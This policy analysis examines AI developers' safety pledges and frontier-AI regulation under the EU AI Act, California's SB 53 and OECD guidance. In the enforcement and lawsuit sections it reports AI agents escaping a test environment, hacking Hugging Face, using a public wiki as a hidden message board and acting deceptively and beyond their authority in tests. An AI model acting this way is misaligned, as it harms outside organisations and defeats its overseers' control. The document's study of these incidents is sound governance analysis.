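In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments for its new Astra models, including assessments of "loss of control", the danger that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. OpenAI had committed to publishing them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The allegation comes from a critic, but it could be more serious for OpenAI than the earlier disputes because California now has a law on the subject.

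In each of the 2025 cases the company eventually published something, which suggests that public pressure gets companies to report, though slowly. Grok 4's users had no model card for six weeks, and any harm that a warning might have prevented could have happened in that time.

### What the pledge added

The first three company safety frameworks came out before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its framework eight months earlier, and OpenAI also published before the summit, so the pledge can't explain either one. The pledge may have influenced Google DeepMind's framework, which appeared only days before the summit and may have been timed to coincide with it.

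The pledge probably caused some of the other nine frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published similar documents within days of one another, just before a deadline they had agreed to, which would be unlikely if the deadline had played no part. The two companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had no framework in 2026. But both are Chinese companies under different rules, and two companies that did sign, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published one either.

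Some of the nine would eventually have written a framework without the Seoul commitments. The European rules took effect six months after the Paris summit, and companies could anticipate them. The Seoul commitments may have brought the work forward by only a few months for companies that those rules would have forced to write one. That is still useful, because regulators could draw on existing frameworks.

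The later frameworks also tend to be weaker. In METR's 2025 comparison, all three companies that had a framework before Seoul included thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development, but only three of the other nine did. Companies that wrote a framework because they had promised to may have cared less about its contents.

There is less evidence that the pledge changed how companies build and release models. In mid-2026, two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as only partly implemented. It listed Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented, but Anthropic's rating was the company's own assessment.

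A large developer can write a safety framework with little effort. The harder part of the Seoul pledge was the promise to hold back a dangerous model, and a company can publish a framework on time without ever having to keep that promise.

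## When keeping a safety promise was costly

A promise to hold back a dangerous model requires no sacrifice from a company until it has such a model. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025 even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Sixteen months later OpenAI could no longer rule out severe risks in cybersecurity, and keeping its promises began to take time and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have each loosened a promise and later held something back.

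### OpenAI's exception for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to the safeguard rules in its framework. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

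There is a reasonable case for this exception. Once anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public less but still drive customers away. The duty to announce an adjustment also helps, because outsiders would know the company had used the exception.

The other conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival's model already offers the dangerous help, OpenAI could argue that almost any loosening adds little to overall risk. Staying stricter than the rival keeps OpenAI from having the lowest standards, but it doesn't stop standards from falling. A third company with a similar clause could point to OpenAI's new level and go a little lower, and OpenAI could then loosen again in response.

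In that update, OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, a loosening that competition from rivals doesn't explain. Its usage rules and investigations of influence campaigns would cover persuasion instead. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made previously compulsory testing for political disinformation voluntary.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

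Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would no longer follow its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such rule. It instead sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap for Anthropic, and risk reports that outsiders review. An appendix deals with commitments related to competitors.

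Anthropic cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation, and said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

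Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is an argument against easing the restrictions. Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and a safety pledge is likewise supposed to hold a company to its promise when it later wants to break it.

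Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it, but employees, customers and officials who had relied on the old promise had no say in the change.

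The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The Seoul text has no exception for cases where rivals are careless. It allows companies to revise their approach as the science develops, but competition and a lack of regulation are not scientific developments. OpenAI's clause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text for the same reason.

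### Would pausing alone make things worse?

The argument against a lone pause depends on how much of its lead a careful company would lose and how much safety it would gain. In a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does.

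Suppose also, to complete the example, that the careful company has a 50% chance of being first and that a pause would reduce this to 40%. The overall chance of a good outcome would then fall from 70% to 68%:

*without a pause: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%*

*with a pause: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%*

Anthropic is right on these numbers, but they leave out the safety improvements a company would pause to make. If the extra time raised the 80% to 85%, the overall chance would return to 70%, and any larger improvement would make the pause worthwhile. So would rivals slowing down in response, if that let the company keep its place.

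Nobody knows the true figures, so a company can usually find estimates that justify continuing. Every developer can also regard itself as the careful one. If they all reason this way, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all paused.

This argument is still serious, and a company that ignored it could do harm. But it is stronger against stopping indefinitely than against a short delay. The 2023 promise had no time limit, and Anthropic could have replaced it with a commitment to delay for a fixed period when its safeguards fell behind.

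### OpenAI slows work on Astra

The US government intervened before OpenAI had to give up much to keep its own promises. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 in stages, opening access customer by customer. OpenAI's pledges had little to do with that delay.

They had much more to do with the next one. In early August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The concern was that Astra might, without human help, find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release while it strengthened its security controls (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI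 pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*).

The published 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI cited that threshold when it explained the pause. It acted on preliminary evidence, though it could have waited for proof that Astra had reached the threshold. The pause matches a prior pledge more closely than any other act of restraint by an AI developer in 2026.

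OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the government was already watching OpenAI's releases. The company might have slowed down even without a framework. The framework probably still helped, because it gave safety staff an agreed threshold to point to.

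OpenAI's sacrifice was real but limited. Its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could otherwise have used that capacity for research or sold it. But the company had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after announcing the pause.

OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as a model approached its strictest threshold, when a company has most to gain from weaker safety rules. New evidence is a good reason to revise them, and the revision may make them stricter, but the old and new thresholds will deserve a close comparison.

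### A model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was also more deceptive in tests.

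OpenAI does not appear to have published a promise that required this decision. Its 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It listed a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a research subject, without a threshold. OpenAI might have made the same decision under its rules on cyber safeguards, but the "bar" in Jain's statement isn't one of the framework's thresholds.

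On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding good results. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices, so it seems to have held GPT-6.1 Astra to a standard it had not yet written into a public rule.

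There were also commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers let AI agents use their accounts and files, and might sue if an agent goes beyond its instructions and does expensive damage. A poor release could have hurt sales of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company that cannot serve all its existing customers loses less by delaying a new product. Politics may have mattered too, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

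The safety concerns may still have been sincere. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a close race, evidently because of its safety tests. But the decision is better evidence of good judgement in September 2026 than of a binding pledge, and a company under more financial pressure might judge differently.

The shelving held OpenAI back only briefly, as it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, OpenAI says that it tests models for alignment before its own staff use them widely, and that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

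### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.

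Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). It also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety-related projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

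Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and much of the progress continues with it. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

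Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects both waiting periods to achieve more than the pretraining delay, if developers keep applying them as AI automates more of its own development.

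| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts are very uncertain, and the estimate of two to three days doesn't show that Anthropic's delay was pointless. Six weeks of security work could stop a criminal group or a foreign government from stealing the model. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic achieves by January, which outsiders will struggle to check.

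They will also struggle to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have announced a gap that was already in its schedule. Moving 100 staff would be harder to explain this way, and an employee who knew the delay was fake could expose it.

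Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). By contrast, companies' shares fell when they joined the Climate Leaders programme. But Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and its share price was volatile, so one morning's trading is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little.

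No earlier pledge seems to have required the delay. Anthropic had removed its rule on pausing nine months before, and Amodei describes the standard the company applied in November as a recent decision. Commercial and political motives could also explain the delay. A thief who copied the weights would take Anthropic's most valuable asset, and a company that asks Congress to slow its whole industry is more persuasive if it has already slowed down.

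The delay does weaken one argument from Anthropic's leaders, who had suggested in February that a single company could not slow down without help from regulators. By November their company had slowed down, if only for six weeks, while the United States still had no general law that would make Anthropic's rivals wait.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Twelve days before Amodei announced the delay, and one day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000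 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Their charge is also consistent with Anthropic ranking first in the Future of Life Institute's index, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe.

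In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the strategy that the statement attacks, whether or not he meant the essay as a reply. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

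He also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, so it is much weaker than the 2023 policy, which tied a pause to whether particular safeguards were ready.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, and sometimes doesn't. He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than it has without losing all its influence.

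The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally. It thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. On this view, the fact that no company can solve the problem alone is a reason to seek an agreement quickly rather than to drop a promise to pause.

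OpenAI has also begun to argue for shared rules. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, and that this weakened its competitive position. It now wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. If its rivals had to meet the same thresholds, OpenAI would have much less need for its 2025 exception. But the proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

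## When voluntary promises gain legal force

No law stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from loosening their safety frameworks. But a frontier developer that doesn't follow its own published framework may now be breaking the law, at least in California.

Companies can bind themselves by signing a contract, as clothing brands did with the Bangladesh Accord. Governments can also give promises legal force. A law can require a company to follow whatever policy it publishes, which is California's approach to frontier AI. A regulator can accept a code as evidence that a company is meeting a legal duty, and companies outside the code then have to show compliance some other way. The EU does this for disinformation and for AI. Courts can punish a company for misleading customers or investors about its conduct, even if no law required it to make a promise.

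### The EU disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first version of the EU's disinformation code in October 2018. According to the European Commission, this was the first time the industry had agreed on its own standards for fighting disinformation. The companies promised to label political adverts, close fake accounts and help researchers, but the code set no targets and let them report on their own progress.

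In its September 2020 evaluation, the Commission found that the code had made platforms more open about their policies, but that they applied it unevenly across countries and that no common indicators existed to measure its effect. The most visible change was that the platforms opened searchable archives of political adverts in Europe before the 2019 European elections. Facebook, Google and Twitter had opened similar archives in the United States before they signed, so the code may only have led them to open the European ones sooner.

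A much more detailed version followed in June 2022. It now contains 43 commitments and 128 specific measures, and the largest platforms must report every six months, with figures for individual countries. Outsiders could therefore see far more of what platforms did, but not whether it worked. Signatories had promised "structural indicators" to track how common disinformation was, but by February 2025 they had produced only pilot studies, and the Commission and national regulators were still calling for the indicators, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*.

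Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. It faced no penalty for leaving, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to it that August. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The code also covers advertising archives and researchers' access, so leaving it did not free X from similar duties.

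In July 2024, national regulators urged the remaining signatories to turn the code into a formal code of conduct under the act (Kroet 2024, Euronews). The change took effect on 1 July 2025, and all the major platforms except X agreed to it, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. The European Commission explains that full adherence may now count as an appropriate way for a very large platform to reduce its risks, and that independent auditors check compliance every year. A platform that breaks the code does not automatically break the law, but it can no longer cite full adherence as evidence that it is reducing its risks.

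Platforms also promised less as the code gained legal force. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the fact-checking commitments before the conversion. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, found that the large platforms had signed up to nearly a third fewer measures than in 2022. Legal risk may not be the only reason, since Meta was ending its American fact-checking programme the same month and the political mood in the United States had changed. But signatories could choose their commitments one by one, so they could easily drop any that had become risky.

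The first reports since the conversion cover July to December 2025. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* notes that these reports describe what the signatories say they are doing. At each stage the EU got more information about platforms' efforts, and from 2025 it also got outside audits, but there is little evidence on whether people saw less disinformation.

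### The EU code of practice for AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was backed by law from the start. The Commission published it in July 2025, just before the AI Act's duties for these models took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

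Developers must obey the EU AI Act whether or not they sign the code of practice, but signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply. For signatories, the European Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code, which it says makes enforcement more predictable (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers that don't sign have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions.

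Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. MLex (2025) also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list.

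Mistral, which never published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, signed the EU code. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They don't always have to publish it. The EU may therefore have obtained a framework from Mistral where the Seoul pledge did not, but the public can't check.

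#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone under these rules. It still lacked that power in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

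The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. It can demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines also cover false or incomplete answers to the Commission's questions (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

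The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 developers, most of which had not been in informal talks with the office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

OpenAI submitted an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it received the report. Later that week a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

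The Commission does not appear to have fined any AI developer or withdrawn a model under these powers by early December. Enforcement had begun only four months earlier, a short time for a regulator, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at the start (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The threat of enforcement may still influence developers, because a recall would hurt them far more than answering questions honestly.

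The act also contains a less noticed way to make promises binding. Cornelißen explains that the Commission normally holds talks with a developer before ordering it to act. The developer can offer commitments in those talks, and the Commission can then make them legally binding. A developer might promise more in the talks than in a public pledge, because the Commission could otherwise order it to withdraw its model.

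### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Illinois has since passed a similar law, as has New York with its RAISE Act, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

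| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
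| Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

These state fines are small for the companies. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The same company could face a fine of $600 million under the EU's rules. New York's legislature had voted for fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down before signing the bill in December 2025.

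In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which detailed rules would work. Under this approach, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks what they say. The evidence can then inform stricter laws.

This leaves companies free to promise very little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore would not have made Anthropic keep its promise to pause, which the company dropped after the law took effect.

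#### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that high cybersecurity risk alone did not trigger the requirement, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). A company that writes its own rules can benefit from ambiguous wording.

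The group's September allegation is less open to interpretation. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the law. It promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, though SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks.

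California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December. If these omissions go unpunished, other developers may conclude that they can ignore inconvenient parts of their frameworks too.

#### The breach the law missed

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 did not require it to report. The state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the hack physically hurt nobody.

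In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor such models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, but not a model that deceived its own developer without attacking anyone else. The proposal would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so it would put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than a promise to do the same thing alone.

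### Punishing false safety claims

When SB 53 falls short, California can use its older Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits misleading business practices. An activist sued Nike under that law in 1998 over the company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court allowed the case to proceed, and Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. No court had ruled that Nike's statements were false, but the case made it riskier for companies to boast about following their codes.

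On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same law and under public nuisance law. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

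OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Even if that is true, it may be a poor defence, because the state's case rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards. A better defence would be that those statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that they described only the models OpenAI had released.

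The case could matter more for safety promises than SB 53 has so far. The state doesn't need to prove that anyone was injured, and it is seeking a court order as well as penalties. The penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but the total could be large if a court counts each misled user as a separate violation. The state will first need evidence, though, and it accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

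Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies behind xAI under the same law. They want a court to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their case is harder to bring than the state's because, since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the conduct cost them money or property. Under that rule, the activist who sued Nike probably could not sue today.

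Investors can also sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price. Anthropic has faced this risk since its shares began trading in November 2026. But American courts often treat general promises of good conduct as aspirations that no reasonable investor would rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it.

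A developer that says it takes security seriously has little to fear from a shareholder lawsuit over false statements. If it says that two people must approve every download of a model's weights, and then doesn't follow that rule, a shareholder could show that the statement was false. Laws against false claims therefore make specific promises more believable, but they also give lawyers a reason to advise removing them. The platforms that dropped commitments from the disinformation code may have followed similar advice.

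### Attempts to weaken the laws

Some American politicians want to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ban on enforcing state AI laws until the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

Developers have also sought federal rules. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

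One national standard would be simpler for developers than several state laws, and could be stronger. But the Anthropic draft would have made it very hard to block a model, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Barmann reports that a comprehensive federal bill had still not passed by mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement would leave American developers with fewer legal reasons to keep their promises.

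The EU has already narrowed a law based partly on the OECD Guidelines. The Guidelines recommend that companies carry out due diligence, which means finding, preventing and accounting for harm in their operations and supply chains. In 2017 France required its largest companies to publish and carry out a due diligence plan, which courts can order them to improve. The EU followed in 2024 with a directive that drew on the OECD's approach and covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In December 2025, after businesses complained about the cost, EU negotiators agreed to raise those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop the EU-wide rules on liability to victims, and delay the duties until 2029. Multinationals below the new thresholds can still face complaints under the Guidelines.

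## Using the OECD procedure against an AI developer

AI developers can also face complaints under the OECD Guidelines, and National Contact Points (NCPs) now have a more detailed standard for judging them. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how the Guidelines apply to companies that build, supply or use AI systems. The guidance is voluntary, like the Guidelines, but the OECD expects NCPs to find it useful when they decide whether a company has followed the Guidelines.

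### What the OECD asks of developers

The guidance has six steps, which companies should repeat throughout the life of an AI system.

| Step | Examples of what a developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Adopt policies | Set limits on the risk it will tolerate, give its board responsibility for how it handles AI, and let staff report concerns |
| 2. Find the risks | Keep a register of its AI systems, consult people who could be harmed, and consider theft or internal misuse of a model before release |
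| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm | Red-team its systems, secure model weights, release models in stages, and train a smaller model if it isn't confident that a larger one would be safe |
| 4. Track the results | Review or audit its own safety work, and share information about incidents |
| 5. Tell the public | Publish details of its safety tests and "meaningful information for all new significant releases" |
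| 6. Put right any harm | Compensate people, apologise or change its practices, and cooperate with bodies that handle complaints |

These are examples and not a checklist, so an NCP could not find a company at fault merely for skipping one. It would have to decide whether the company's precautions as a whole were adequate for the risk.

Much of this overlaps with frontier developers' safety frameworks. The OECD's list of high-risk uses begins with AI that makes it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But most of the other seven examples concern everyday decisions in areas such as hiring, exams and border control. The list doesn't mention cyberattacks or loss of control. The OECD left the range of risks open so that the guidance would not go out of date. An NGO could therefore argue that loss of control is covered, especially since step 3 recommends being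 able to deactivate a system that behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the OECD's guidance for not spelling out the many ways AI can harm people and the environment. A fuller list would have made complaints easier to argue. OECD Watch still recommends that campaigners use the guidance in complaints.

The guidance on when to stop is weaker than the Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. The OECD advises stopping once significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might not meet that test at release, because the harm could be months away.

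Unlike OpenAI in 2025, the OECD makes no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. But it suggests that companies weigh any precaution against the other risks it might create and the benefits of using the system. A developer could use that advice to argue that a unilateral pause would only help less careful rivals.

### Complaints so far

Nobody appears to have brought an NCP complaint against a frontier developer by early December 2026, though a recent one might not be public yet. The OECD counted 13 complaints about information and communication companies in 2025, nearly double the sector's historical average. The sector includes social media and telecommunications companies as well as AI companies, and the OECD does not say whether any of the 13 complaints concerned an AI developer. The closest completed case is the one against Uber, which dealt partly with decisions made by algorithms.

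Campaigners have taken their complaints about AI developers to bodies other than NCPs. Two European groups have complained to the United Nations that OpenAI is failing to address the climate harms of its data centres, according to Focal News' *OpenAI Hit with UN Human Rights Complaint Over AI's Climate Footprint* (2026). The complaint went to independent UN human rights experts, who can question a company publicly but do not offer mediation as an NCP does.

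Others have gone to court in California. More people could file an NCP complaint than could bring a private lawsuit under the state's Unfair Competition Law, because NCP complainants don't have to show that they lost money or property.

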